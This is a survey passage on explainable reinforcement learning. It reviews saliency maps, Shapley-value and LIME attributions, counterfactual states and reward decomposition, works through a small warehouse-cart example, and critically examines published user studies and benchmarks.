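Saliency maps are hard to check because researchers seldom know what an agent relies on. To create a known cue, Greydanus and colleagues added "hint pixels" encoding a strong expert agent's preferred move to the top of each Atari frame, then trained new agents to imitate the expert. Control agents had the same training but saw random hint pixels. After three million frames, both groups scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play. The saliency maps showed a clear difference between the two groups in all three games.

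Thirty-one students then watched videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout, first without maps and then with them. They had to decide which agent had the more robust strategy. The correct answer was the control agent, because the other depended on its hints.

| | Can't tell | Agent using hints | Control agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video only | 16.1% | 48.4% | 35.5% |
| Video with saliency map | 16.1% | 25.8% | 58.1% |

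With the maps, 67.7% of the students also identified the hint pixels as the first agent's main source of information. This is good evidence that maps can expose a bad strategy that viewers can't see in an agent's play. The test favoured the maps, though, because the cue was an obvious foreign object in a corner of the screen where nothing else should matter. Everyone saw the videos without maps first, so some of the improvement may have come from a second viewing.

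Puri and colleagues tested SARFA on 40 chess players rated between 1600 and 2000. The players tried to solve 15 puzzles of about their own level, either without a saliency map or with one of three kinds of map. The maps explained the moves of Stockfish, a strong chess program. SARFA works with Stockfish because the method needs only a value for each move.

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
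|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 seconds |
| Squared change in output | 40.84% | 70.95 seconds |
| Fall in Q-value | 24.60% | 102.26 seconds |

Players who saw the squared-change maps did worse than players with no map. According to Puri and colleagues, these maps confused people by highlighting pieces unrelated to the tactic. They also write that the Q-value maps were slightly better than no map, but their results show the opposite.

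The study shows that SARFA's maps make good hints for a person looking for the right move, but not that they describe Stockfish's calculations accurately. The same limitation applies to another of the paper's tests, in which three experts marked the important pieces in 100 puzzles and SARFA matched their choices better than the other two methods did. A program could find a move in a way no expert would, and an accurate map of its calculations would then score badly.

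### Testing what people read into the maps

Atrey, Clary and Jensen made the best-known criticism of saliency maps for agents in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019). They searched 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence for claims about agents' behaviour, with 46 such claims in total. All 46 treated the highlighted areas as the agent's focus, and 40 also explained the behaviour. Only 3 claims were supported by any further experiment.

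Greydanus and colleagues made one of the untested claims. Their map of a Pong agent highlighted the agent's own paddle and little else, not even the ball. They inferred that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that reliably beat its predictable opponent. This may be right, but the map alone is not enough to show it. Atrey and colleagues consider some other claims untestable, such as that an agent playing Seaquest had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

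They propose splitting each claim into three parts: the objects that are salient, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and the behaviour that results. A researcher can then change the game so that the claim predicts what the map should show. Changing pixels is not enough, because blurring a brick produces a picture that the game itself would never draw. Atrey and colleagues used Toybox, a rebuilt set of Atari games in which an experimenter can move the bricks or enemies themselves. They tested three hypotheses on agents trained with one algorithm, A2C:

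- **Aiming at tunnels in Breakout.** Agents often dig a tunnel through the wall of bricks, and the map lights up around it. If the agent has learned to aim at tunnels, the highlight should follow the tunnel when the experimenter shifts the bricks sideways. Instead it grew weaker when the bricks moved left and stronger when they moved right, and it did not survive a mirror reflection of the scene.
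- **Using the score in Amidar.** In this maze game, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route. The experimenters froze the score, reset it, randomised it or made it count down. The agent's reward fell by different amounts, but the saliency of the score hardly changed.
- **Watching for nearby enemies in Amidar.** Enemies seemed to become more salient as they approached the player. Over 1,000 frames, the researchers found no consistent link between distance and saliency, and moving enemies closer had almost no effect.

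None of the hypotheses held up. The researchers concluded that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent's behaviour and suggesting hypotheses, but cannot explain the behaviour by themselves.

Atrey and colleagues did not test the 46 published claims they surveyed. They tested three hypotheses of their own, written after watching episodes, although the one about tunnels resembles claims in the literature. A failed hypothesis does not prove that the map was wrong. An agent that had learned to hit one part of the wall, rather than to aim at tunnels in general, would produce the same lopsided map, and the error would lie in calling this "aiming at tunnels". In Amidar, changing the score harmed the agent's play, so the map correctly marked the score as important, but it could not show how the agent used the score.

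### Do the maps depend on what the network learned?

A saliency map might also reflect the image more than the agent. Replacing an image classifier's learned parameters with random numbers barely changes the maps that some methods produce, which suggests that these methods mainly trace the edges of objects. Huber, Limmer and André (2021) ran this test on agents in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*. They trained deep Q-networks on four games and used five perturbation methods to make maps for 1,000 states of each game. They then randomised the network one layer at a time, starting from the output, and measured how similar the new maps were to the originals.

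Most of the methods passed because their maps changed a great deal. The method of Greydanus and colleagues was an exception. Randomising the output layer changed its maps little, even though that layer has the most direct effect on the agent's choice. Huber and colleagues tried two fixes. Covering regions in black instead of blurring them made hardly any difference, but scoring only the chosen action made the maps depend much more on the output layer. This supports Puri and colleagues' criticism that the original score mixes all the actions together.

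LIME, a general method covered in the next section, passed by two measures of similarity but failed by a third, which compares edges. Huber and colleagues attribute this to LIME dividing the image into patches before it runs the network, so the patch boundaries are the same whatever the network has learned. *Playing the network backward* (2026) finds the same pattern in image classifiers. After full randomisation, LIME's maps kept an edge correlation of about 0.86 on two networks, although the ranking of the pixels had changed considerably.

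Passing this test is a minimum requirement. *Playing the network backward* notes that a method can be sensitive to a network's parameters without being faithful to the network's reasoning. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the test only as a complementary check because the test has known shortcomings.

Huber and colleagues therefore added a test of fidelity that reverses the procedure of removing important pixels and watching performance drop. They began with a completely obscured frame and uncovered 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the frame, in the map's order of importance. If the map is accurate, the network's output for the original action should recover quickly. They measured this recovery with both the Q-value and the *advantage*, which is how much better the action is than the state's overall value. The two can differ because some pixels, such as those showing the score, may indicate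 that the game is going well without favouring any action. Most of the methods regularly highlighted the score, but none of the SARFA maps the researchers examined did.

No method did well on every measure. When pixels were hidden by turning them black, SARFA was best at finding the pixels that drive the advantage in three of the four games. It scored 1.70 in Pac-Man, compared with 0.06 for a random map. When pixels were replaced with random noise instead, SARFA's score in Pac-Man fell to −0.74, below the random map's −0.22. In Frostbite and Space Invaders, the random map beat every method on this measure.

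Switching SARFA's own perturbation to noise raised its Pac-Man score in the noise test to 1.12 but lowered its performance in the black test to about that of a random map. Each map shows how sensitive the agent is to one way of hiding parts of the image, so changing the method may change which pixels appear to matter.

### Predictions that an experiment can check

Later studies combine maps with changes to the game, as Atrey and colleagues recommended. One of them, *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024), found a serious problem in Pong, a game that researchers had studied for years. The study built an agent that chooses its moves with a decision tree. The tree showed that the agent was comparing its paddle's height with the enemy paddle's and largely ignoring the ball. This works because the game moves the enemy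 paddle to follow the ball, so the heights of the ball and the enemy paddle have a correlation above 99%.

The researchers then made the enemy invisible but left it playing. The tree agent and the ordinary neural network agents all dropped to the level of random play. Saliency maps for the neural network agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which is what a sensible player would watch. The maps did identify the enemy paddle as relevant, but they gave viewers no reason to suspect that the agents could not play without seeing it.

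In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) use the Pong case to argue that saliency maps can mislead viewers about what an agent relies on, and that only altering the game can expose an agent's shortcuts. They made small changes to 17 games. Most of the changes, such as stopping the cars in a game about crossing a road, should not make the game harder for people. Every type of agent they tested scored lower overall on the altered versions.

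Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) judge saliency maps more favourably in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They add up the saliency of all the pixels in each object and average it over a fixed set of 50 images, rather than interpreting single frames by eye. Because the images stay the same throughout training, any change in an object's share of the saliency must come from the network. They compute saliency mainly with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output's score back through the network layer by layer, dividing it among the neurons that contributed.

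In Breakout, agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN ended up with about 60% of their saliency on the bricks, compared with about 20% for agents trained with A2C and PPO. If saliency reflects what the agents use, changing the bricks should hurt the DQN and QR-DQN agents more. When Beylier and colleagues changed the bricks' colour, those agents lost nearly all their reward, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing the colour of the wall or the score display, which had little saliency, did not affect any of the agents. The difference in saliency also appeared with three other ways of computing the maps.

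A similar test used a version of Pong with a second ball that earned no reward. The agents' saliency maps still gave this ball some weight, and in a separate test the agents sometimes pursued it. Swapping the colours of the two balls did not change which ball the agents preferred.

These experiments answer part of the criticism by Atrey and colleagues. Researchers can use saliency maps to correctly predict which change will make an agent fail, provided that they compare many agents and then test the change. But someone has to label the objects in advance, so the method could miss a cue that nobody labeled. It also shows how much an object matters but not what the agent does with it, and the shortcut in Pong was a problem with how the agent used an object.

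### Saliency maps in 2026

Researchers still use maps to describe what an agent is doing. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) divides a simulated flight into phases according to its saliency maps. In the first 140 steps, the maps suggest a balance between safety and reaching the target, and from step 200 the target dominates. The paper concludes that by then the agent's focus has shifted entirely to its goal. Moving the target or the no-fly zone in the final phase would test that conclusion directly.

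Other papers compute measurements from saliency maps. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026) measures how tightly the gradients cluster in the image to compare two network designs. In one design, the pixels that affect the policy become more concentrated as image resolution increases, while in the other they stay spread out. *STAR* (2026) studies robots that follow instructions in words, and uses gradients to check whether a predicted movement depends on the pixels of the object the robot is supposed to handle.

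Saliency maps are now also used in training. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps only the pixels with the largest gradients and uses the result to guide what the network learns to represent. *XAI-Guided Fourier Domain Generalisation for Pure-Simulation Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses maps from a trained driving agent to decide which parts of a simulated scene it can safely alter, so that a new agent learns to cope with differences between the simulator and the real world. Researchers can judge these maps without interpreting them, by whether the new agent performs better, but better performance would not prove that the maps had picked out the pixels the first agent relied on.

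## Shapley values, LIME and counterfactual states

Many agents receive a list of numbers instead of an image, such as the lengths of the queues at a road junction or the charge left in a battery. Researchers often score these inputs with Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide the result of a joint effort fairly among those who took part. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties can pass a law together and none can do so alone, so each gets a third of the credit. Researchers explain an agent in the same way, by treating its input features as the parties and dividing a number that the agent computes among them.

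### Dividing the credit for the cart's choice

The Shapley value of feature *i* is

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

Here *F* is the set of all *n* features, *C* is any group of them that leaves out *i*, and *v*(*C*) is the number when only the features in *C* are known. The bracket is the change from also learning feature *i*. The fraction in front averages this change over every order in which the features could become known.

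Take the warehouse cart when its battery is low and the shelf is far. The number to explain is the Q-value of going to the shelf minus the Q-value of charging. It is positive when the cart goes to the shelf and negative when it charges. In the four states, it is:

| Battery | Shelf | Q(shelf) − Q(charge) |
|---|---|---|
| High | Near | 4 |
| High | Far | 2 |
| Low | Near | 1 |
| Low | Far | −4 |

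The formula also needs a value for cases in which a feature is unknown. One option is to average over all the states that fit what is known, treating the four as equally likely:

- **Nothing known:** (4 + 2 + 1 − 4) / 4 = 0.75
- **Only the low battery known:** (1 − 4) / 2 = −1.5
- **Only the far shelf known:** (2 − 4) / 2 = −1
- **Both known:** −4

If the battery level comes first, it moves the number from 0.75 to −1.5, a change of −2.25. If it comes second, it moves the number from −1 to −4, a change of −3. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, and the same steps give the value for distance:

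$$\phi_{\text{battery}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(-2.25) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-3) = -2.625$$

$$\phi_{\text{distance}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(-1.75) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-2.5) = -2.125$$

Both features push the cart towards charging, the battery slightly more. The two values add up to −4.75, which is the actual value of −4 minus the average of 0.75.

This property is called efficiency, and the formula has three others. Symmetry means that two features that always make the same difference get the same credit. Nullity means that a feature that never makes a difference gets no credit. Linearity means that the credit for a weighted mixture of two policies is the same mixture of the credits for each. Shapley proved that no other way of dividing the credit has all four properties.

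The scores can still mislead. A low battery makes the cart charge only if the shelf is also far, but adding the battery's score to the average gives 0.75 − 2.625 = −1.875, as if a low battery were enough. This happens because the formula splits the effect of the combination between the two features. The rule "if the battery is low and the shelf is far, charge" shows that both conditions are needed, which the scores do not.

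### What the background states assume

The states that fill in for unknown features are called the background. Changing them can change the explanation a great deal, even though the cart and its decision stay the same:

| Background | Starting value | Battery | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four states, equally likely | 0.75 | −2.625 | −2.125 |
| Only "high battery, near shelf" | 4 | −4.5 | −3.5 |
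| Only "low battery, near shelf" | 1 | 0 | −5 |

In the last row, the battery gets no credit because it is also low in the background state. The scores in that row explain why the cart charges now but would not have charged beside the shelf with the same battery level. A Shapley value is always relative to a background, so a chart of scores is incomplete unless it specifies the background used.

When features are related, a second choice is how to fill in the missing ones. The *marginal* approach ignores the known features, which can produce impossible states. The *conditional* approach uses only values that are likely given the known features. The two approaches agree for the cart's four equally likely states because battery level and distance are independent. They would differ if the battery tended to be low when the cart was far from the shelf.

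Beechey and colleagues illustrate a drawback of the conditional approach with a model that returns its first input and ignores its second. If the two inputs are correlated, the conditional approach gives the second some credit, because knowing it helps to predict the first. The marginal approach correctly gives it zero. For example, with the Pong agents that followed the enemy paddle, a conditional background would probably credit the ball even if an agent ignored it. A marginal background could avoid this, but only by testing the agent on screens that would hardly ever appear in the game.

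### Kernel SHAP, DeepSHAP and LIME

Computing exact Shapley values requires a value for every possible group of features. Each added feature doubles the number of groups, so a state with 36 features has almost 69 billion. SHAP, a software package that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, offers several ways to approximate Shapley values.

Kernel SHAP tries a sample of the groups. For each one, it keeps the chosen features, fills in the rest from the background and records the model's output. It then fits a simple sum to these results, with one number per feature. If a group has *k* of the *n* features, its weight in the fit is proportional to

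$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{k}\,k\,(n-k)}$$

Groups with almost none or almost all of the features get the most weight. With these weights, and if the numbers assigned to the features must add up to the full change in output, the best fit is the Shapley values. The method needs only inputs and outputs, so it works on any agent.

DeepSHAP works only on neural networks but is faster. It compares the network's activations on the actual input with those on a background input, and passes the difference in output back through the layers to the features. Averaging over several background inputs gives approximate Shapley values without testing thousands of groups of features.

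LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", approximates the model rather than the Shapley formula. It generates variations on the input, runs the model on them and fits a simpler model, usually a weighted sum, to the results, giving priority to variations close to the original. The weights in that sum are the explanation. For an image, LIME switches whole patches on and off instead of changing individual pixel values.

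A weighted sum cannot represent a combination such as the cart's. The best fit to the cart's four states, counted equally, predicts −3.25 for a low battery and a far shelf, but the true figure is −4. Shapley values must add up exactly, so they split the missing −0.75 equally between the two features. LIME leaves it as an error that an engineer can measure.

### Traffic lights, power grids and game bots

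*Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications* describes two uses of SHAP on agents that control traffic lights. In one, SHAP scores showed how the length of the queue of cars affected how long the agent chose to delay the lights. In the other, Rizzo and colleagues (2019) used the scores to explain why the agent changed the signal. An engineer can check such scores against common sense, since a long queue ought to favour a green light.

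*SPOTting the Future* (2026) argues that scores for a single moment leave out things a traffic operator needs to know. Scores for the present queues cannot show a queue that has yet to form. In the paper's simulated junction, the agent recommends a signal and a person decides whether to follow the advice. The study includes a disruption designed to expose what SHAP misses, so it does not show how often the problem would occur in ordinary traffic.

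Zhang and colleagues (2020, 2021) used SHAP on agents for emergency control of power grids. They applied it to the agent's estimate of a state's value, so the scores show which measurements raise or lower that estimate, but do not directly show which ones made the agent act.

The clearest practical success comes from the games company NetEase. *XRL-Bench*, by its researchers Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024), describes a fault in the bots for a fighting game. Expert players follow a basic attack immediately with a special move, but the bots attacked twice first. SHAP scores for the second attack showed that the main factor against the special move was an input that marked it as unavailable. The engineers found that, because of a programming error, the software failed to register after an attack that the bot was still on the ground. Once they fixed the error, the bots learned the expert sequence.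 The repair therefore served as a test of the explanation, and most interpretations of feature scores are never tested in this way.

### Actions, value estimates and performance

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, showed that earlier studies had mixed up a feature's effects on which action the agent chooses, how much reward it predicts, and how much reward it actually gets. Researchers had run SHAP on whichever output was available, the policy or the value estimate, without working out what the scores meant.

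Measuring actual performance takes an extra step. The method hides some features from the agent in the state of interest. There, the agent mixes the actions it would take in all the states that fit what it can still see, in proportion to how often it visits them. Everywhere else it follows its normal policy. The value of a group of features is the average return that results:

$$v(C) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[G_t \mid S_t = s\right]$$

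where μ is the altered policy. In effect, the method asks how much worse the agent would do without the information.

The cart example shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose that the cart's Q-values are accurate, all four states are equally common, and the cart does not revisit the state with a low battery and a far shelf. With both features hidden, it would charge with probability ¼, because it charges in one of the four states. Its average return would be ¼ × 6 + ¾ × 2 = 3. With one feature visible, the probability rises to ½ and the return to 4. With both visible, the return is 6.

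| Number explained | Features hidden | Features visible | Battery | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of charging | 0.25 | 1 | +0.375 | +0.375 |
| Estimated value of the state | 7.25 | 6 | −0.625 | −0.625 |
| Actual return | 3 | 6 | +1.5 | +1.5 |

A low battery and a distant shelf lower the value estimate because they make a failed trip more likely. Information about them is still useful, because the cart can use it to avoid such a trip. An engineer who ran SHAP on the value estimate and read the scores as effects on performance would wrongly conclude that the battery sensor was making the cart perform worse.

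Beechey and colleagues give examples of both kinds of mistake. On one small grid, the best move is north in every square, so hiding the agent's position does not change its move. Scores based on the value function still give the vertical coordinate −0.5 in one square, because the coordinate helps to predict how far away the goal is. In noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, the best possible result is always a draw, so the value estimate is the same in every position. All the scores based on it are therefore zero, even for the two squares that show the agent must block a winning line.

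Scores for the policy can also mislead. If an agent turns left at a junction because of a road sign, the sign explains the turn but contributes nothing to performance if both roads are equally short.

Additional information can have a negative score. In a taxi simulation, seeing the destination before the passenger was on board reduced the agent's performance. When the agent could see the destination but not the passenger, it was more likely to drive to the destination too early.

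A weakness of the performance scores is that they depend on how the agent would act with features hidden, which nobody has observed. The 2025 paper illustrates this with two agents that both turn right at a sign giving a direction and a distance. One agent would guess without the direction, so the direction gets all the credit. The other would also turn right on seeing the distance alone, so the direction and distance share the credit equally. The mixing rule is an assumption about how the agent would act, but it is a reasonable default because it stays as close as possible, on average, to the original policy.

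Beechey and colleagues point out that the SHAP package uses the marginal approach, which treats features as independent, although an agent's features rarely are. SHAP also averages outputs, which makes no sense when the output is the number of an action. If action 1 is "left", action 2 is "jump" and action 3 is "right", averaging "left" and "right" gives "jump". Applying SHAP to the probability of each action avoids this averaging problem.

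*BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the performance method to explain a policy's habits. A habit can be a fault even when no single choice looks wrong, as when a music service plays the same song for 10% of requests. The method would measure how strongly a policy shows a habit and divide that number, instead of the return, among the features. Rachum and colleagues have not yet built it.

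### Learning to predict the scores

Performance scores take a lot of computation, since every state and group of features requires a separate estimate of future reward. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train neural networks to approximate Shapley values. One network learns what the agent would do, on average, when some features are hidden. For performance scores, a second learns the resulting return. A final network learns to output the Shapley values of all the features at once. After training, each new explanation requires only a single run of this final network.

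Beechey and Şimşek checked the method on a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, where they could calculate exact values. The mean squared error fell below 0.01 for every network. But errors carried over from one network to the next, which made the final scores less accurate than they would have been with exact inputs.

They then moved to versions with 24 to 36 features, the largest with at least 280 billion states, and explained only the choice of action. Training stabilized after about the same number of updates in each version. This shows that the method can run at that size, but its answers can't be checked because nobody can compute the exact values. The last network may be reproducing the mistakes of the first. In one example the scores looked sensible, giving no credit to the unused rows of the board or to an early guess that later ones had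 made redundant.

A shortcut replaces the first network with one state, sampled at random each time. On the small game, this halved training time and removed the error the first network had passed on. The researchers also found that the scores can keep up with an agent that is still learning if the explaining networks are updated at least ten times for each update of the agent. Continuous features remain difficult because the agent's experience covers few of the possible states. The researchers have not tested whether people find the scores useful.

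### Comparing the methods in XRL-Bench

In 2022, Milani and colleagues called for benchmarks with standard tasks and measures, and for people to take part in the evaluation. XRL-Bench provides the standard tasks and measures but not the human evaluation. It covers six tasks: a commercial basketball game with 520 features, three simple control games with 4 to 12 features, and Breakout and Pong played from images.

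It compares seven methods on the four tasks with lists of features. Four of them are DeepSHAP, LIME, SARFA and blurring, and two more use gradients. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline input to the actual one, and GradientSHAP combines this idea with SHAP. The seventh, Xiong and colleagues' own TabularSHAP, trains a large collection of decision trees to imitate the agent and calculates Shapley values for the trees, which is much quicker than calculating them for a network.

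The fidelity tests come in two pairs, each with one test for the important features and one for the unimportant ones. The first pair sets features to zero and counts how often the agent's action stays the same. The second pair adds a little random noise to the features and measures how much the agent's output changes. Each pair gives eight results across the four tasks.

| Method | Best result when features are set to zero | Best result when features get noise |
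|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 7 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| LIME | 0 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients | 0 | 2 |
| GradientSHAP | 0 | 1 |
| SARFA | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSHAP | 0 | 0 |
| Blurring | 0 | 0 |

TabularSHAP's lead in the first pair is substantial. In Flappy Bird, it was the only method for which removing the features it rated important changed the action more often than removing those it rated unimportant. But in Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, adding noise to the features TabularSHAP rated unimportant changed the output more than adding noise to those it rated important. As with saliency maps, the best method depends on how the tester alters the input.

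Setting a feature to zero is also a questionable way to hide it. In Cart Pole, zeros describe a pole that is upright and still, so zeroing a feature gives the agent misleadingly favorable information instead of removing information. Xiong and colleagues also scored each method under two definitions of "important" and kept the better result, which makes every method look somewhat stronger than it would in practice.

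On images, DeepSHAP was best at finding the pixels whose removal changed the action in both games. The benchmark also measures stability, which is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. DeepSHAP did best on three of the six tasks. The methods differed most in speed. In the basketball game, TabularSHAP took 0.003 seconds per explanation, while LIME and GradientSHAP took roughly 10 seconds. The benchmark does not include any tests with human participants.

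### What would have to change?

A counterfactual state is the nearest state in which the agent would have acted differently. For a state *s*, a policy π and an alternative action *a′*, it is

$$s' = \arg\min_{x}\; d(s,x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi(x) = a'$$

where *d* measures the distance between two states. The cart with a low battery and a far shelf has two such states, because changing either feature would send it to the shelf. "It would have gone if the battery had been high" is easier to understand than a score of −2.625, and it correctly implies that the low battery was necessary. A related kind of explanation keeps the state and compares the consequences of different actions, which makes it an expected outcome method.

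For an agent that sees images, a counterfactual explanation has to be a whole new image. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, trained a network to rebuild game screens from the agent's probability for each action and a compressed description of the screen, from which training has removed clues to the agent's action. Changing the probabilities produces a similar screen on which the agent should choose a different action.

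A user study tested the generated pictures with a Space Invaders agent that could not see its own ship. The agent scored about as well as a normal one, and viewers could not reliably identify it from videos. Thirty people saw the generated pictures, and another thirty saw the closest matches from 25 million recorded frames.

| | Identified the flawed agent, video only | Identified it after explanations | Also named the exact flaw |
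|---|---|---|---|
| Generated pictures | 57% | 90% | 60% |
| Closest real frames | 63% | 47% | 17% |

The real frames were accurate but often differed from the original in many irrelevant ways, while the generated ones differed less from it but had small visual faults. In the flawed agent's pictures the ship never moved, which gave viewers a strong clue. Spotting an object that never changes is easier than working out what an agent is trying to do.

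*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) treats generating counterfactual states as image translation, like turning a photo of a horse into one of a zebra. It groups screens by the action the agent takes, then trains a network to move a screen from one group to another while changing as little as possible. The altered screens produced the intended action in 46% to 70% of cases, compared with 17% to 28% for an older method.

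In a user study, 81 people examined three Pacman agents that were rewarded for different things and tried to identify the objects that mattered most to each. Out of 3, people without counterfactuals scored 0.8 on average, those with the older counterfactual pictures 1.18, and those with the new ones 1.65. The improvement from the new pictures was significant. However, people with counterfactuals were no better at choosing which agent to use for a given goal, and no more satisfied with the explanations.

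These results need some caution. Roughly half of the new pictures for these agents would not have produced the stated action, so participants learned partly from false examples. The researchers also excluded people who never looked at the counterfactuals, a rule that could not apply to the control group. This and other rules removed seven of the 30 people in the group with the new pictures but nobody in the control group, which may have left the first group more attentive.

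### States the agent could actually reach

Gajcin and Dusparic argue that methods built for classifiers measure distance wrongly. Two states can differ in one feature yet be many actions apart, or have no path between them. The cart can get from a low battery to a high one by charging, but it may run flat before it gets from a far shelf to a near one. Counting changed features treats the two alternatives as equally close.

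*Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin, 2025) sets out five requirements for a counterfactual explanation. The agent must act differently in the counterfactual state (validity), and a path must connect that state to the original (reachability). The path should be short (recency), the state realistic (plausibility), and the result likely even when chance plays a part (certainty). Gajcin's method, RACCER, searches through sequences of actions for states that score well on these requirements. In a user study, its counterfactuals helped people understand an agent better than a baseline method's did. Gajcin also tested *semifactuals*, which have the form "even if the battery had been fuller, the cart would still have charged". People rated them highly but did not understand the agent any better.

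In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) released EARL, a software library that includes an adapted version of GANterfactual-RL and three versions of RACCER. The original RACCER searches a tree of possible futures. RACCER-Advance explores futures with an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps and varies the best candidates. RACCER-Rewind goes back several steps and looks for a different past that would have led to a different decision.

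They compared the four methods on a simulated bike-sharing system with five stations and 38 features. The agent decides which station to take bikes from, where to send them and how many to move. Each method found a counterfactual for 99 of 100 states.

| Method | Time per explanation | Share of features changed | Possible states |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | Under 0.001 seconds | 69% | 82% |
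| RACCER | 191 seconds | 31% | 100% |
| RACCER-Advance | 35 seconds | 57% | 100% |
| RACCER-Rewind | 71 seconds | 59% | 100% |

GANterfactual-RL generates counterfactual states quickly, but only after more than half a day of training, and nearly a fifth of the states it generated broke a basic rule, such as a station holding more bikes than it has room for. The RACCER methods avoid such invalid states by moving through the simulator, so they need a simulator that can restart from any chosen state.

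Even RACCER's explanations changed about 12 of the 38 features, which is a lot for an operator to compare. Any change of action also counted in the comparison, so a state in which the agent would move six bikes instead of five could be a counterfactual. An operator is more likely to ask why the agent did not send bikes to a particular station, and a state that leads to one specified action is harder to find. Gajcin and colleagues did not test the explanations on users of the system.

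## Expected outcomes: explaining an action by what should follow

Expected outcome methods describe what the agent expects to follow from its action, often beside what it expects from an alternative. Saulières groups them by what they show. Here is how each kind might explain why the cart charges when its battery is low and the shelf is far:

| What the method shows | Possible answer | Listings |
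|---|---|---|
| Rewards | Charging gives up a little delivery reward and avoids a large penalty for running flat | 10 |
| States | Charging raises the battery level, which lets the cart reach the shelf | 12 |
| Probabilities | Charging first gives a better chance of completing the delivery | 4 |
| Sequences | The cart will charge, drive to the shelf and make the delivery | 5 |
| Later actions | Charging makes it possible to go to the shelf afterwards | 1 |

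Two papers appear in two rows each. One of them, by Dodson and colleagues (2011), describes a system that advises students on which course to take by naming the later courses they could then take.

### One Q-value for each type of reward

The cart's Q-values are 6 for charging and 2 for going to the shelf, but these totals do not show what it stands to gain or lose. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, split the totals into meaningful parts. The designer writes the reward as a sum of types, and the agent learns a separate Q-value for each type *c*:

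$$R(s,a) = \sum_c R_c(s,a) \qquad\qquad Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

Suppose that the cart's two types of reward, for deliveries and for getting stranded, contribute as follows:

| | Delivery | Stranding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | +7 | −1 | 6 |
| Go to the shelf | +9 | −7 | 2 |
| Difference | −2 | +6 | 4 |

The bottom row is the *reward difference explanation*. Charging loses 2 points of delivery reward, because the delivery comes later, but it saves 6 points of stranding penalty.

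A game may have ten or more reward types, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also define a *minimal sufficient explanation*. It starts with the total disadvantage *d* of the chosen action, which is 2 for the cart. The positive part is the smallest set of advantages that adds up to more than *d*. Avoiding stranding has an advantage of 6, so it is enough by itself to explain the choice.

The negative part shows why all of those advantages are needed. Suppose an action has advantages of 5, 3 and 1 and disadvantages of 4, 2 and 1. The disadvantages total 7, so the smallest sufficient set of advantages is 5 and 3, which total 8. Without the 3, the disadvantages of 4 and 2 would be enough to outweigh the remaining 5. The explanation therefore includes the advantages of 5 and 3 and the disadvantages of 4 and 2, and omits the rest.

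### Learning parts that fit together

A decomposition can mislead if the agent learns its parts separately. An earlier method, HRA, updates each type's Q-value as if the agent will always take the best next action for that type. HRA would compute the cart's delivery value as if the cart always hurries, and its stranding value as if it always plays safe. No policy can do both, so the total tends to be too high.

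Juozapaitis and colleagues instead choose one next action for all the types, the one with the highest total:

$$a^{+} = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_c Q_c(s',a')$$

Each part then moves towards its own reward plus its own value for that shared action, *r*ₒ + γ*Q*ₒ(*s′*, *a*⁺), where the subscript stands for the reward type. With a table of Q-values and enough experience, the parts provably converge to the correct values for the best policy. The proof does not cover neural networks, but in a small grid world the network's parts came very close to the exact values.

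The HRA agent failed in the same grid world. When it was directly below a treasure, it kept walking into a wall until time ran out. The decomposed Q-values showed why. Its gold value included some gold it could go on to collect elsewhere, while its treasure value included the reward for taking the treasure, which ends the game.

In Lunar Lander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, the charts exposed two other problems. The designers had added *shaping rewards*, extra rewards for behaviour such as staying upright, to guide the agent's learning. These dominated the choice of action even when the spacecraft was close to the ground, and the penalty for crashing had hardly any influence. The HRA agent also assigned large positive values to reward types that could only be negative. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this to the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network's parameters. It had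 produced small errors early in training, and later updates amplified them.

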